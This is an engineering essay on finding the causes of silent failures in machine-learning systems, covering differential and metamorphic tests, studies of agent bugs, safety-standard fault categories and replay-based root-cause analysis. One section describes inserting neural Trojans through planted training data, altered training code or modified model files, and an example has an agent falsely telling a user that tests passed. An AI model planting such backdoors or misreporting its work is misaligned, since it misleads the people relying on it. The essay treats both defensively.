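*Metamorphic tests* change a program's input in a way that should change its output by a known rule, and they can find only bugs that break that rule. For the straight-line program, adding 10 to every label should add 10 to every prediction. At x = 1, a correct program's prediction rises from 3 to 13, while the faulty program's rises only from 2.43 to 6.71. Doubling every label does not reveal the bug, because the faulty program's predictions double exactly, as they should.

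A tester can check that an image network's answer for one picture does not depend on the other pictures processed with it. Suppose a faulty program subtracts the batch's average score from each score. Two pictures with scores of 2 and 4 then get −1 and 1. If the tester replaces the first picture with a copy of the second, both get 0, so the second picture's result has changed even though the picture is the same. Gwardys used a test of this kind to find a real bug in GCViT, an image network in the popular collection timm. A service running a network with such a bug could give different answers for the same picture at different times, which someone might mistake for a random hardware fault.

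A network can break a relation because of its training data, even when the code is correct. For example, it should detect the same pedestrians in a street scene and its mirror image, in mirrored positions, but it may miss some in the mirror image because its training data contained few people on that side of the road. A broken relation is better evidence of a bug when the relation follows from the program's mathematics, like the one about adding 10 to every label.

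Developers can also compare two implementations of the same calculation, which software engineers call *differential testing*. For the straight line, a standard formula gives w = 2 and b = 1 directly, while the faulty program gives w = 2.43 and b = 0. But if both programs read the labels from the same wrongly sorted file, they will produce the same wrong line. When the results differ, the developer has to work out which program is wrong.

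### How many bugs the quick checks find

Gwardys combined 18 quick checks into one tool, which needs only a model and one batch of examples and takes about a second for a typical model. One check measures the loss before training. An untrained network with ten classes should give each a probability of about 0.1, so its loss should be close to ln 10, or 2.30. A very different value suggests a mistake in the loss calculation or the starting weights.

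Gwardys tested the tool by putting 17 kinds of silent bug into healthy models. The tool found 78% of the bugs in 191 models from families that were not used to develop it. An older set of four checks found 40%, and a program that monitors training for problems found 48%.

Results on bugs from real projects were much worse. A tool of this kind could reach only three of 28 silent PyTorch bugs that other researchers had collected from Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, and only three of 18 silent training errors in a second collection. The artificial bugs were mistakes in the model and its training step, which the tool examines, but most of the errors in the source of the second collection were in software for training on many machines, in compilers and in the libraries themselves. A developer whose model passes all 18 checks has therefore ruled out some common mistakes,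 but can't yet conclude that the data caused the problem.

The second collection comes from TrainCheck, a system that Gwardys also describes. TrainCheck records correct training runs, works out rules that hold in all of them, and raises an alarm when a new run breaks one. It detected 18 of 20 real silent errors within one training step, but it needs correct runs to work out its rules, and developers seldom have any for a new kind of model.

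### Bugs in training and serving frameworks

Training a large language model takes many GPUs, and the software has to divide each calculation among them and combine the results. The same calculation is simpler on one GPU, so programmers are less likely to get it wrong. *TTrace* (Jiang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses the single-GPU version of a model, usually a small one, as the reference for a differential test.

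Finding a bug by comparing loss curves can be slow. In one example, a bug made no visible difference at first, and the loss took 4,000 steps, or more than six hours, to drift 3% from the reference. Developers often become suspicious only when the loss differs by a few percent, so they could easily have missed this bug in a shorter test.

TTrace instead runs both versions for one step from the same weights and data, and compares the numbers inside them. For a block of numbers A from the reference and the matching block B from the many-GPU version, it computes

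$$\frac{\lVert A - B \rVert}{\lVert A \rVert}$$

Some difference between the two versions is normal. In bfloat16, rounding alone can change a number by up to about 0.4%, and such changes can grow from layer to layer. To find out how much difference to expect, TTrace runs the reference a second time with inputs altered by about the size of a rounding error. It then flags any difference between the two versions that is larger than expected.

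One wrong layer makes all later layers look wrong. To find the original mistake, TTrace feeds the same inputs to each part of the network in both versions, so that errors cannot pass from one part to the next. The paper's example is a bug in the table that turns words into numbers. Each GPU holds part of the table, and a mistake in deciding which entries belong to which GPU makes the program pick the wrong entries. The rest of the network then trains on the wrong numbers and adjusts to them, much as the straight line adjusted to a missing b.

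In Megatron-LM, a widely used framework for training large models, TTrace detected 11 known bugs and three new ones. The method depends on a correct reference, so a mistake that both versions share will go undetected. Testing a small model for one step could also miss a bug that appears only at full size or late in training.

Even correct model code can give wrong results if the software beneath it is faulty. *Demystifying the Silence of Correctness Bugs in PyTorch Compiler* (2026) examines bugs in the program that translates PyTorch models into faster instructions. It notes that earlier research on silent bugs mostly covered users' code and deep learning libraries, with little attention to compilers. Safety standards call for developers to justify their confidence in such tools. The libraries are hard to test for the same reason as training programs. *LLM-Powered Silent Bug Fuzzing in Deep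 Learning Libraries* (2026) sorts their silent bugs into nine categories and concludes that no single rule can detect them all. For example, finite differences can detect wrong gradients, but other categories need other tests.

Bugs can also appear after training, in the software that runs a finished model for its users. Anthropic reported in 2025 that such bugs had caused some of Claude's poorer answers.

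### Bugs in agent software

An *agent* is a program that lets a language model plan a task, use tools such as a web browser or a command line, and act on the results. When an agent makes a foolish mistake, users naturally suspect the model. Two studies from 2026 examined what developers and users reported to projects that build agents.

In *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI*, Shah, Morovati and colleagues (2026) collected problem reports and fixes from 40 popular open-source Python projects. They used GPT-4.1 to filter out items unrelated to bugs, then sampled 385 of the remaining 13,602. Two researchers sorted the faults in the sample by type, symptom and root cause.

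The most common root cause, at 28.0%, was data in the wrong form for the component receiving it, such as a missing value where the code required a number. Changes in other software the project relied on accounted for 21.9%, poor handling of the agent's record of its progress for 14.1%, and changes in the interface to the language model for 11.6%. These percentages are out of 361 faults because the published counts of root causes do not add up to 385.

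None of the twelve root causes is a wrong answer by the model itself, but this doesn't mean that such answers are rare. The researchers looked for problems that a change to the project's code or documentation had resolved, and such a change can't usually correct a model's wrong answers. They also filtered out problems that developers could not reproduce, and a model that answers differently each time would cause many of those. One of the 145 agent developers surveyed wrote that many failures they saw were outputs that looked correct but were logically wrong.

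The study is more informative about faults that showed up in the agent's behaviour. In 24 of the faults, the agent repeated steps, lost track of the conversation or broke the rules of its role. The researchers traced 12 of these to the way the software handled the agent's record. If the software drops an instruction from that record, the model never receives it and seems to the user to ignore it. These cases are few, but they suggest checking what the model received before blaming its training.

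Zhang, Uddin and colleagues (2026), in *Engineering Pitfalls in AI Coding Tools*, studied three agents that write software: Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI. They took bug reports that the companies had closed by 12 December 2025 and removed duplicates, user mistakes and reports about abandoned features. That left 3,864 bugs, 2,343 of them in Claude Code. The researchers developed their categories on 600 reports and then classified the rest by hand, with these results:

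| Root cause | Bugs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Connections to other software and services | 826 | 21.4% |
| Configuration and installation | 613 | 15.9% |
| User interface | 430 | 11.1% |
| Operating system and other surroundings | 404 | 10.5% |
| The model's logic and behaviour | 385 | 10.0% |
| Limits on time, memory or text length | 313 | 8.1% |
| Four smaller categories | 893 | 23.1% |

The 10.0% includes 145 cases in which the model did not follow instructions and 122 in which its output was wrong or misleading. It also includes 80 in which the tool misidentified the available model or the user's subscription, which seems more like an ordinary software bug. Without those 80, the model's share would be 7.9%. The share varied between tools, at 6.8% for Claude Code, 13.1% for Gemini CLI and 15.4% for Codex.

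These figures are shares of bug reports, so a user can't infer from them how likely it is that the model caused a particular failure. Zhang and colleagues expect people to report problems that stop their work but to tolerate or correct poor answers. They also counted a wrong answer as a bug only if the tool gave it consistently. They identified causes from the reports and discussions without reproducing the bugs, so some of the causes may be wrong.

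Misattribution can also happen inside the agent. Zhang and colleagues found that many failures began with an earlier command that had failed without a clear error message. In a hypothetical example, an agent runs a program's tests but gets no output because the tests never started. The model takes the empty output to mean that the tests passed and tells the user that the code works. Anyone who reads only that last message will see a false claim by the model.

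## Whether a data-driven failure is a separate kind of fault

Investigators can agree on exactly why a car missed a pedestrian in the snow and still disagree about what to call the cause. Suppose the developers collected no pictures of snow, and the chips and code worked as they should. One view is that the car had no fault in the conventional sense, so the failure needs a third category beside hardware faults and software bugs. The argument for this view has three steps:

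1. A fault is a departure of some component from its specification.
2. In a data-driven failure, the chips and the code meet their specifications.
3. So the system contains no fault in the conventional sense, and the cause belongs in a category of its own.

The category matters in practice because safety standards require different work for different kinds of fault. It can also influence whom people hold responsible.

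### Whether the system contains no fault

The 2004 definition of a fault as the cause of an error does not mention a specification. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021) uses much the same definition for aircraft, trains and cars. By that definition, the missing pictures of snow are a fault because they caused the network's error. The argument depends on the narrower definition in step 1, which many engineers use in practice.

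Step 2 can be true, as the four-unit network showed, but it is hard to establish for a real system because some bugs and defective chips leave the training loss almost normal. Even if step 2 is true, the conclusion doesn't follow from it alone, because the trained model and the training data are components too. For the conclusion to follow, they must also either meet their specifications or have none.

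Burton (2022), in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, accepts that developers can't specify the correct output for every input, but says they can set limits on the model's behaviour. For a pedestrian detector, they would have to define what counts as a pedestrian, how far away and how hidden a pedestrian can be before the network is no longer required to detect them, and how many misses in a row the car can tolerate.

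Whether the miss in the snow is a fault then depends on how the developers wrote the requirement. If the requirement allows the network to miss one pedestrian picture in 1,000, this miss could be within the specification. If the network must detect every fully visible adult within 50 metres, the same miss breaks the specification, and the network is faulty even in the narrow sense. The developers could therefore remove the fault by relaxing the requirement, without changing anything in the car.

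Training data can also have requirements. If the requirements called for 5,000 pictures of snow and the developers collected none, the data set was faulty. If nobody thought of snow when writing the requirements, the data met them and the requirements were wrong. Engineers have long recognised faults in specifications. Khlaaf similarly distinguishes safety from meeting the developers' intentions, since a system can do exactly what they intended and still cause harm.

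A weaker claim still holds, which is that the cause of a failure can lie outside the chips and the code, as Cheng and colleagues wrote in 2018. *Path Analysis for Effective Fault Localization in Deep Neural Networks* (Hashemifar, Parsa and Kalaee, 2023) points out that a misclassification does not necessarily imply a bug, because no network can guarantee complete accuracy. But a cause outside the chips and the code is not enough to make the failure a different kind of fault from those that safety engineers already recognise.

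### A design mistake like any other

In *Responsible and Regulatory Conform Machine Learning for Medicine*, Petersen, Potdevin and colleagues (2022) classify biased data sets and fragile models as systematic errors. In their view, these errors come from an imperfect design process, much as software bugs do. The definition of a systematic failure in IEC 61508 supports this view, because a network trained without images of snow will fail on the same snowy picture every time until the developers change the data and retrain it.

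Petersen and colleagues note that this reasoning has a gap because IEC 61508 does not explicitly classify machine learning failures. The standard does generally assume that software faults are systematic, which would make all faults of a learned model systematic too.

A more substantial reply is that some error remains even after careful design. Delseny and colleagues describe three sources of error in learning. Let $f$ be the correct function, $h^*$ the closest function that the chosen type of model can represent, $\hat{h}$ the best function that the training data can identify, and $h'$ the one that training actually finds. If *d* measures the distance between two functions, then

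$$d(f, h') \le d(f, h^*) + d(h^*, \hat{h}) + d(\hat{h}, h')$$

Suppose a developer fits a straight line to x². No line matches the curve, which accounts for the first distance on the right. Training on a few unrepresentative examples produces a line worse than the best one, which adds the second. Stopping the training early adds the third.

All three distances result from decisions about the model, the data and the search, so it is reasonable to call them design mistakes when a better decision was available. But nobody knows the correct function for detecting pedestrians, and no choice of model and data is certain to reduce all three distances to zero. Sizeable ordinary programs also keep some bugs, but a programmer who finds one can usually correct the lines responsible. A network has no such lines, and retraining it to correct one error changes many weights and may cause another.

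The usual checks on software also miss these errors. According to Burton, methods that prevent mistakes such as division by zero suit the programs that train and run a model but are not well suited to finding weaknesses in the model itself. A reviewer could approve every line of the car's code without learning that the network had never been trained on snow.

It therefore makes sense to treat data-driven faults as systematic faults that have their own origin and need their own checks. "Data-driven" describes where a fault began, so the term can apply to a fault whose behavior is systematic.

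### Failure probabilities for something that does not wear out

Safety standards set no target probabilities for software. In *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety*, Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues (2022) explain that software fails systematically, giving the same output whenever it receives the same input in the same state. They agree that learned components also fail systematically, but argue that they need target probabilities anyway. The standards do set targets for a whole safety function, such as collision avoidance, and any systematic faults left in the software make that function fail more often. Learned components are likely to contain such faults, and developers have good methods for estimating how often inputs will expose them.

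In an example from Kläs and colleagues, a network may miss at most 0.2% of stop signs without giving a warning, and the developers want to be 99.99% confident of this. If they test it on 100,000 pictures of stop signs, it must miss fewer than 149. A rate of exactly 0.2% would produce 200 misses on average, but the limit is lower because a worse network could do well on the test by luck. The test pictures also have to resemble the roads where the car will drive. Kläs and colleagues assume that the network fails in every situation outside the intended conditions, so if these make up 0.05% of all situations, the permitted rate in the test drops to about 0.15%.

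Braband, of the train manufacturer Siemens Mobility, and Schäbe, of the testing company TÜV Rheinland, go further in *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence* (2020). They propose that a model's wrong outputs should count toward the limit on dangerous random failures. If a function were allowed one dangerous failure per ten million hours of use, for example, its developers might allot 40% of that rate to worn hardware and 60% to the model.

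A fault can have a failure probability without being random in the engineers' sense, as in the earlier example of fleet statistics. A network's failure rate also depends on the inputs it receives. Suppose a detector misses 20% of pedestrians in snow and 0.1% otherwise. If 1% of pedestrians appear in snow, it misses about 0.3% overall. In a country where 20% of them do, the same detector misses about 4.1%.

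Errors can also cluster. If a detector missed a person in 0.3% of pictures, and each miss were independent of the others, it would miss ten in a row about once in 10²⁵ attempts. But successive pictures taken in a snowstorm are all alike, so it might easily miss the same person in ten of them in a row. Burton therefore suggests that requirements limit successive errors as well as the average error rate.

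Khlaaf's warning about methods that assume random breakdowns also applies to *failure modes and effects analysis* (FMEA), which lists the ways each part can fail and the consequences. According to Khlaaf, such hardware methods rely on parts with clear functions and measured failure rates, such as the average time between breakdowns. They also miss failures that emerge from the whole system. For example, a detector and a braking program might each meet their requirements but together react too late.

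Burton nevertheless proposes an analysis similar to FMEA for learned models. It lists weaknesses such as unreliable detection in snow, along with their causes and the safety goals they could violate, where an FMEA of hardware would list worn parts. Khlaaf accepts FMEA for component defects as long as it belongs to a wider assessment of the system, so the two disagree less than they seem to. Engineers can reuse the method of listing failures and their effects, but they should not assume that a network fails at a constant rate or that its errors are independent.

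### How the standards classify the causes

The main standards differ in what they cover:

| Document | What can cause harm |
|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Malfunctions due to random hardware faults or systematic faults |
| ISO 21448 | Functional insufficiencies and foreseeable misuse |
| ISO/PAS 8800:2024 | Output insufficiencies, systematic errors and random hardware errors of AI elements |
| VDE-AR-E 2842-61 | Problems with autonomous systems, including uncertain outputs |

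Putzer and Wozniak's *Trustworthy Autonomous/Cognitive Systems* describes ISO 21448 (SOTIF) as complementary to ISO 26262. A detector that cannot handle snow fits ISO 21448 better, because nothing in it has broken.

ISO/PAS 8800 comes closest to recognising a third category. Its scope, which BSI's *Road vehicles safety and artificial intelligence* reproduces, lists output insufficiencies separately from systematic errors and random hardware errors. The three terms may overlap in practice, though. A systematic mistake in preparing the data can cause an output insufficiency in the network, so one failure might fit both terms.

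These categories also don't separate data-driven causes from others. Suppose a programmer writes a rule that ignores objects less than 50 cm tall, so that a car won't brake for litter. The car may then fail to brake for a crawling child. The code does what its author intended, so the cause is a functional insufficiency, even though the rule didn't come from data.

Nolte, Salem and colleagues (2025), in *What's Really Different with AI?*, argue that standards and research separate AI-related problems too strictly from others. Any automated car has to deal with situations that its developers did not foresee, whether they wrote its rules by hand or trained a network, so defining the situations it must handle is a problem for both kinds of car. Nolte and colleagues consider data set quality and model performance to be specific to AI. They also point out that ISO/PAS 8800's definition of an AI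 model includes older expert systems, which draw conclusions from stored knowledge and may have learned nothing from examples.

VDE-AR-E 2842-61, an application rule from the German electrical engineering association VDE, applies to autonomous systems in any industry. A diagram of the rule in Adler's *Das Spaltmaß für KI-Systeme* (2022) places hardware, software and AI side by side as technologies that each need their own development process. VDE's *Development and trustworthiness of autonomous/cognitive systems* (2025) lists the part of the rule on development at the level of these technologies as valid.

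The rule treats uncertainty as a separate problem. Johner Institute, a medical device consultancy, includes the uncertain output of data-driven models among the problems it addresses, and describes uncertainty as its addition to existing regulations. Adler distinguishes three sources of uncertainty: the limits of the learned model, poor input (in rain, for instance), and differences between the expected and actual conditions of use.

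An official class of "uncertainty-related failures" would be a third category by name, but neither Johner Institute nor Adler mentions one. The only way to know whether it exists is to check the definitions in the rule itself. Uncertainty can be measured without such a class, as Kläs and colleagues do when they estimate the probability of wrong outputs while treating the underlying faults as systematic.

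### Two routes to the same failure

Burton's causal model adapts the sequence of fault, error and failure to learned models. A limitation in the training data or the network's structure causes an *insufficiency* in the model. A triggering condition in the input then exposes it, and the model gives a wrong output. Unless other software corrects or suppresses that output, the system can act unsafely.

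Burton places faults in the *execution platform*, the hardware and software that run the model, on a separate route. He leaves those faults to established standards such as ISO 26262 and notes that a similar chain of causes applies to them. For the car in the snow, the two routes might look like this:

| Step | Insufficiency in the model | Fault in the platform |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | The developers collected no pictures of snow | A memory cell is defective |
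| Weakness | The network is unreliable in snow | One stored weight can change |
| Trigger | A person appears in falling snow | The program reads the changed weight |
| Error | The list of detections is empty | The list of detections is empty |
| Lack of correction | The tracker has no earlier detection to use | The tracker has no earlier detection to use |
| Failure | The car doesn't brake | The car doesn't brake |

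Both causes produce the same wrong output, an empty list, so the car's log can look the same in either case. A separate radar that detects the person could prevent the failure whichever the cause. Other protections work against only one cause, such as collecting pictures of snow for the data-driven failure or adding error-correcting memory for the hardware fault.

The model clearly separates the routes when the platform fault occurs in the finished car. It is less clear about faults that occur earlier, while a program prepares the data or trains the network. These faults begin in software or hardware but leave an insufficiency in the trained network.

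### Hard cases

Suppose a script is meant to remove damaged pictures from the training data, but a programming mistake makes it remove every dark picture as well. The network then learns nothing about night driving. This is a software bug by origin, because the script does not do what its author intended. But the script isn't in the car, and the car's own code and chips are sound.

Now suppose the developers wrote the script to remove dark pictures because they thought them too poor to be useful. The same pictures remain, and training could produce the same weights. This time the cause is data-driven, since the code did what they intended. An investigator can't tell the two cases apart from the trained model and would have to compare the script with a record of what the developers wanted.

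Medical regulation deals with this difficulty by requiring separate checks. Petersen and colleagues report that manufacturers must validate the software they use to label data, preprocess it and train the model, as well as the model's performance. Testing the script against its requirements could reveal the accidental removal of dark pictures but not the deliberate removal, because in that case the requirement itself is wrong.

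A chip error during training is harder to classify. The fault-injection experiments described earlier showed that a defective chip can alter the final weights even though the loss looks normal. If such an alteration makes a detector miss cyclists, every car that loads the weights will make the same mistake, even on healthy chips. The fault in the finished model is therefore systematic, even if the original chip error was random. Burton's platform route does not cover this case, because the chips that run the model are sound. The model has an insufficiency, but neither the data nor the network's structure caused it.

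The error still originates in a hardware fault, because without that fault the same training process would have produced different weights. If the developers retrain on fault-free chips with the same data and random seed, using a program that gives identical results each time, the error should disappear. If it remains, they should look for another cause.

*Reduced-precision arithmetic* can produce an error without any malfunction. Developers often store weights with fewer digits so that a model runs faster and takes up less memory. Suppose a network detects a person when the sum of three numbers is positive:

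$$0.54 - 0.46 - 0.06 = 0.02$$

If the developers round each number to one decimal place, the sum becomes

$$0.5 - 0.5 - 0.1 = -0.1$$

After its numbers are rounded, the model no longer detects the person, although the chip adds the rounded numbers correctly. If the chip keeps fewer digits than its manual promises, the cause is a hardware design fault. If a program selects the wrong format by mistake, the cause is a software bug. But if the developers chose the format and the chip and program worked as planned, the cause is neither. "Data-driven" does not fit well either, because the original model was right and better data might not be needed. Delseny and colleagues also separate rounding errors from errors that come from learning.

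In that last case the root cause is a design decision about the number format. Hardware faults, software bugs and data-driven causes therefore cover many failures but not all. The rounded model does have a functional insufficiency in the sense of ISO 21448, a broader category than data-driven causes.

### Deliberate attacks

An attacker can exploit or create a weakness in any part of the system. Each of these attacks resembles something that can happen by accident:

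| Part of the system | Accident | Attack |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Snow covers part of a road sign | Someone puts a misleading sticker on the sign |
| Training data | An annotator mislabels pictures | Someone adds mislabelled pictures |
| Training program | A programmer makes a mistake | Someone secretly alters the program |
| Memory in the car | Radiation flips a bit | Someone flips a bit on purpose |

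Recording separately whether someone acted deliberately is therefore more useful than adding "attack" as a fourth cause. A misleading sticker works because the network responds wrongly to it, a weakness that the developers may be able to reduce. Secretly altered code is a software bug as defined here because it does not do what its developers intended, even if it runs exactly as the attacker intended.

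A *neural Trojan* is a hidden behaviour that appears only under rare conditions, such as when a picture contains a particular symbol. Hashemifar and colleagues list several ways to insert one, including planting examples in the training data, altering the training algorithm and changing the finished program file. The car might behave identically in each case, but the place of entry matters because removing planted examples would not help if the attacker had changed the file.

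An attack also makes ordinary failure rates unreliable. A random flip seldom hits the highest exponent bit, but an attacker who can choose the bit will hit it every time. Likewise, a sticker that would almost never appear by chance could appear on many signs once someone discovers that it works.

Khlaaf distinguishes between safety, which protects the surroundings from the system, and security, which protects the system from hostile people or conditions around it. A failure after an attack can involve both, so developers may need to keep intruders out of the training data and limit the harm if an intruder succeeds.

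### Origin, repair and responsibility

Engineers can classify a failure by where it began or by what they have to change to prevent another one. The definition of a root cause combines the two. The repair of the present model is a poorer guide, since very different causes often require the developers to retrain it:

| Cause | Repair of the present model | Change that prevents recurrence |
|---|---|---|
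| No pictures of snow | Add the pictures and retrain | Include snow in the data requirements |
| Script removes dark pictures by mistake | Restore the pictures and retrain | Correct and test the script |
| Chip error during training | Retrain on sound chips | Remove the chip and check later calculations |
| Unsuitable number format | Use more digits or retrain for the format | Test the model in the format the car uses |
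| Planted pictures | Remove them and retrain | Control who can add data |

If the developers retrained the model without fixing the script that removed the dark pictures, the script might remove them from the next data set too. Calling the failure "data-driven" because retraining corrected it would hide the bug in the script.

Classifying a failure by its origin and classifying it by its repair can give different results when nobody can correct the origin. If radiation flips a bit in the car, the origin is a random hardware fault. The designers can't stop the radiation, but they can add error-correcting memory or a check on the network's outputs, so classified by repair, the failure is a lack of protection in the design.

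How a failure is classified affects how responsibility is assigned. Classifying it by origin helps establish who made a mistake or supplied a defective part. Classifying it by the repair that would prevent a recurrence also identifies people who could have prevented the harm without causing the original fault. If a defective chip damages a model during training, its manufacturer supplied the defect, but the model's developers may have left out a check that would have detected it. Neither classification settles legal liability, which also depends on contracts, laws and what people could reasonably have known.

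*Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022) warns that many experts regard misclassifications as features of machine learning rather than bugs. If a company presents such errors as inevitable, it can be harder to hold anyone responsible for the resulting harm. Unclear modelling assumptions also let people blame an unavoidable "bug" instead of taking responsibility for their decisions.

A third category carries the same risk if people take "no fault in the chips or code" to mean that nobody was at fault. Counting wrong outputs toward the allowed rate of random failures could have a similar effect, by making a foreseeable gap in the data look like bad luck. In the snow example, people decided when to stop collecting pictures, approved the data requirements and allowed the car to drive in snow. Under medical device rules, as Petersen and colleagues describe them, regulators examine the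 training data and the training procedure as well as the finished model, so a manufacturer cannot treat the data as separate from its product.

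## Finding which cause produced a given failure

Investigators have to find the cause of a failure before developers can repair the system or anyone can fairly assign responsibility. The basic method is to change one thing, keep everything else the same and see whether the error comes back. In *Counterfactual-based Root Cause Analysis for Dynamical Systems*, Weilbach, Gerwinn and colleagues (2024) ask whether the failure would still have occurred if one part of the system had behaved normally at that moment. They use a simulation to answer this because they study processes such as river flow, where nobody can rerun the past. Investigators of a neural network can often run the actual experiment, because they can give the same picture to the same weights again.

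### Recording the original run

To replay a failure faithfully, investigators need the input, the weights, the software version, the device and the random seed. They should save the input twice, as the raw camera picture and as the numbers that reached the network. Suppose a car's network misses an object after the car's software swapped the red and blue channels of the picture. If investigators replay only the numbers, the network will miss the object every time, and they may blame the network. If they run the raw picture through a correct program, the colours will be right and the network may detect the object.

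A new photograph of the same scene is a poor substitute for the stored image. Pitchai Muthu (2026), in *Edge AI Deployment Beyond Models*, cites experiments by Cidon and colleagues in which 14 to 17% of images got different classifications on different models of mobile device. Image compression and sensor signal processing contributed to these differences.

Restarting a car usually reloads the weights from the stored file, which would erase a flipped bit in memory. Investigators should therefore copy the weights out of memory before they switch anything off.

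A chatbot's input includes the earlier conversation, any documents or tools the model used, and instructions that the user never sees. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, point out that evidence about a system's reliability applies only to the exact configuration that produced it. A replay with an updated tool or a reworded instruction therefore tests a different system.

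### Changing one thing at a time

Suppose investigators have a complete record of the run in which the car missed the woman in the snow. They can then replace one part of that run after another with something they have more reason to trust:

| Step | If the error disappears, suspect | If the error remains, suspect |
|---|---|---|
| Replay on the same device | Something that varies between runs, such as an intermittent fault or the order of additions | A stable cause in the weights, the code or the chip |
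| Replay on another device of the same type | The first device, including its memory | Something both devices share |
| Run an independent program at higher precision | The original software, rounding or a chip design fault | The weights or the input |
| Use the weights saved at the end of training | Damage during export, storage or use | Training, or something before it |
| Retrain with audited code and several seeds | A bug or hardware fault in the original training, or an unlucky seed | The data, labels, objective or network structure |
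| Change the data and retrain | A gap or mistake in the data | Other data, the objective or the network structure |

The second device should be of the same type as the first. A different type of chip usually needs differently compiled software, so a correct answer on it could mean either that the first chip is faulty or that there is a compiler bug. The source of the second device's weights also matters, because a damaged weight copied from the first device's memory will produce the same error on sound hardware.

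The higher-precision run should use a separately written program, which is unlikely to contain the same bugs. Comparing the two runs is a differential test applied to a single failure.

Comparing weights takes little time, so investigators can do it before any of the replays. They need to compare the weights in the device with the released file, which can reveal damage on the device. They also need to compare the released file with the weights that the training program saved at the end of its run, because a mistake during export could leave the wrong weights in both the file and a device that matches it.

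When developers retrain with audited code, they should also retrain with the original code, using several seeds for each. Suppose all five networks from the original code miss the woman and all five from the audited code detect her. If the code made no difference and each network had an even chance of missing her, this result would occur about once in 1,000 attempts, so the difference in the code is a much better explanation. If each version of the code produces some networks that detect her and some that don't, the training process is probably underspecified.

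### Three causes of one wrong answer

The four-point network is small enough to go through the whole procedure. Suppose a written requirement makes "positive" the right answer at the origin, and the developers intend to release the network with b = +0.5. A device in use nevertheless computes

$$f(0,0) = |0| - |0| - 0.5 = -0.5$$

This could have happened in three ways:

- Training ended with b = −0.5, which fits the four examples equally well.
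- Training ended with b = +0.5, but the program that writes the finished weights to the released file has a sign mistake and wrote −0.5.
- The file contains +0.5, but the sign bit of b has flipped in one device's memory.

The device gives the same output everywhere in all three cases, including the right sign for each of the four labelled examples. Further tests on that device's answers can't tell the causes apart, but other comparisons can:

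| Test at the origin | Learned b = −0.5 | Sign mistake at export | Flipped sign bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same device, without reloading the weights | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |
| Another device with the released file | Wrong | Wrong | Right |
| Independent 64-bit program with the released file | Wrong | Wrong | Right |
| Independent program with the weights saved after training | Wrong | Right | Right |

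Reloading the file on the original device would also correct the flipped bit, unless the memory cell is permanently stuck.

If the weights saved after training are already wrong, the next step is to retrain with audited code. If the audited code also gives a positive output at the origin from some starting values of b and a negative output from others, the code did not cause the wrong sign. When the developers add the origin to the data with a positive label and keep the other weights fixed, the loss has a single minimum at b ≈ 0.49, so training reaches a positive output there from any starting value, given enough steps.

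The same extra example would not help if the cause were the sign mistake at export. Training would produce b ≈ 0.49, and the faulty program would write −0.49 to the file.

### Rounding and rare faults

Two correct programs can disagree because they add numbers in different orders. In the earlier example with 100 million, 32-bit arithmetic lost the added 1 in one order but not in the other. With 64-bit numbers, both orders give 1, so rerunning a program at higher precision can show that rounding contributed to an error.

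Investigators can judge whether rounding matters by comparing the likely rounding error with the gap between the network's top two scores. A difference in the order of additions is very unlikely to explain a missed pedestrian if "road" scores 9 and "pedestrian" scores 2, but it might if the scores are 2.002 and 2.001. Even then, rounding would only have decided a near tie, and the developers would still have to ask why the network scored "road" about as high as "pedestrian" when the person was clearly visible.

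Rare faults call for patience. If a fault appears in a share *p* of runs, the chance that *n* independent replays all miss it is (1 − p)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, investigators need

$$n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)}$$

A fault that appears in 1% of runs requires 299 replays. One that appears once in 100 million runs, like some of the defects that Zheng and colleagues found in ByteDance's GPUs, would require about 300 million.

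If 299 replays produce no error, investigators can conclude only that the fault probably occurs in less than 1% of runs under the same conditions. This conclusion assumes that every replay has the same independent chance of producing the error. A chip that produces errors only when hot might never produce one on a cool test bench, however often investigators repeat the calculation.

### Expensive retraining and misleading repairs

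The last two steps in the sequence are often impractical for a frontier model (one of the most capable models of its time), because few companies would repeat a training run as large as Llama 3's to explain one error.

Developers can test a suspected cause without retraining the full model. They can restart from weights saved shortly before a suspected change, train a smaller model from the beginning, or train the existing model a little further on corrected data. These tests take less compute but give weaker evidence. A small model may not make the large model's error, and further training may remove an error whatever caused it, because the model can learn to compensate for a bug or hardware fault.

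The straight-line program with the missing constant b is an example of how extra data can hide a bug. It had learned from three examples and predicted 24.29 at x = 10, where the correct value is 21. Suppose the developers blame missing data and add the correct example for x = 10. The faulty program now finds a slope of about 2.14:

| x | Correct value | Before the new example | After the new example |
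|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2.43 | 2.14 |
| 3 | 7 | 7.29 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 21 | 24.29 | 21.40 |

The error at x = 10 falls from 3.29 to 0.40, but the bug is still there, and the errors at x = 1 and x = 3 have grown. The developers might see the improvement at x = 10 and conclude that they were right about the data. To avoid this mistake, they should check examples far from the repaired one and audit the code before attributing the improvement to the new data.

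### Tracing an error to training examples

When the evidence suggests that the data caused a failure, developers may want to know which of millions of examples were responsible. The most direct way to find out is to remove or change some examples, retrain, and check the error again. *Nonparametric Data Attribution for Diffusion Models* (2025) describes such methods as accurate but typically requiring tens of thousands of retrainings.

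Changing one training example at a time can also miss the cause. In *Debugging Machine Learning Tasks*, Chakarov, Nori and colleagues (2016) give the example of a developer whose five training pictures of cars are all labelled "animal". The classifier then labels a new car as an animal, and correcting one training label doesn't change this because the other four are still wrong.

Chakarov and colleagues score each training example by how often changing its label would change the classifier's answer if other labels were different too. An example with a high score is a likely contributor to the failure, even if changing its label alone wouldn't change the answer. They introduced systematic errors into 10% of the labels in real data sets, and their tool found a significant share of them. Changing the labels with high scores steadily improved the classifier, but it began to get worse when they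 changed labels with scores below 0.28. They tested the method on two kinds of classifier that are much simpler than a modern neural network.

In the car example, the root cause was a software bug in the developer's data-collection script, which produced the wrong labels. Tracing the misclassification to the five pictures would identify the data to correct, but not the bug.

*Influence functions* avoid retraining altogether. They use the trained model's gradients to estimate what would happen if training had left out an example *z*. For a training set of *n* examples, the estimated rise in the loss on a test example *z′* is

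$$\Delta L(z') \approx \frac{1}{n}\,\nabla L(z')^{\top} H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z)$$

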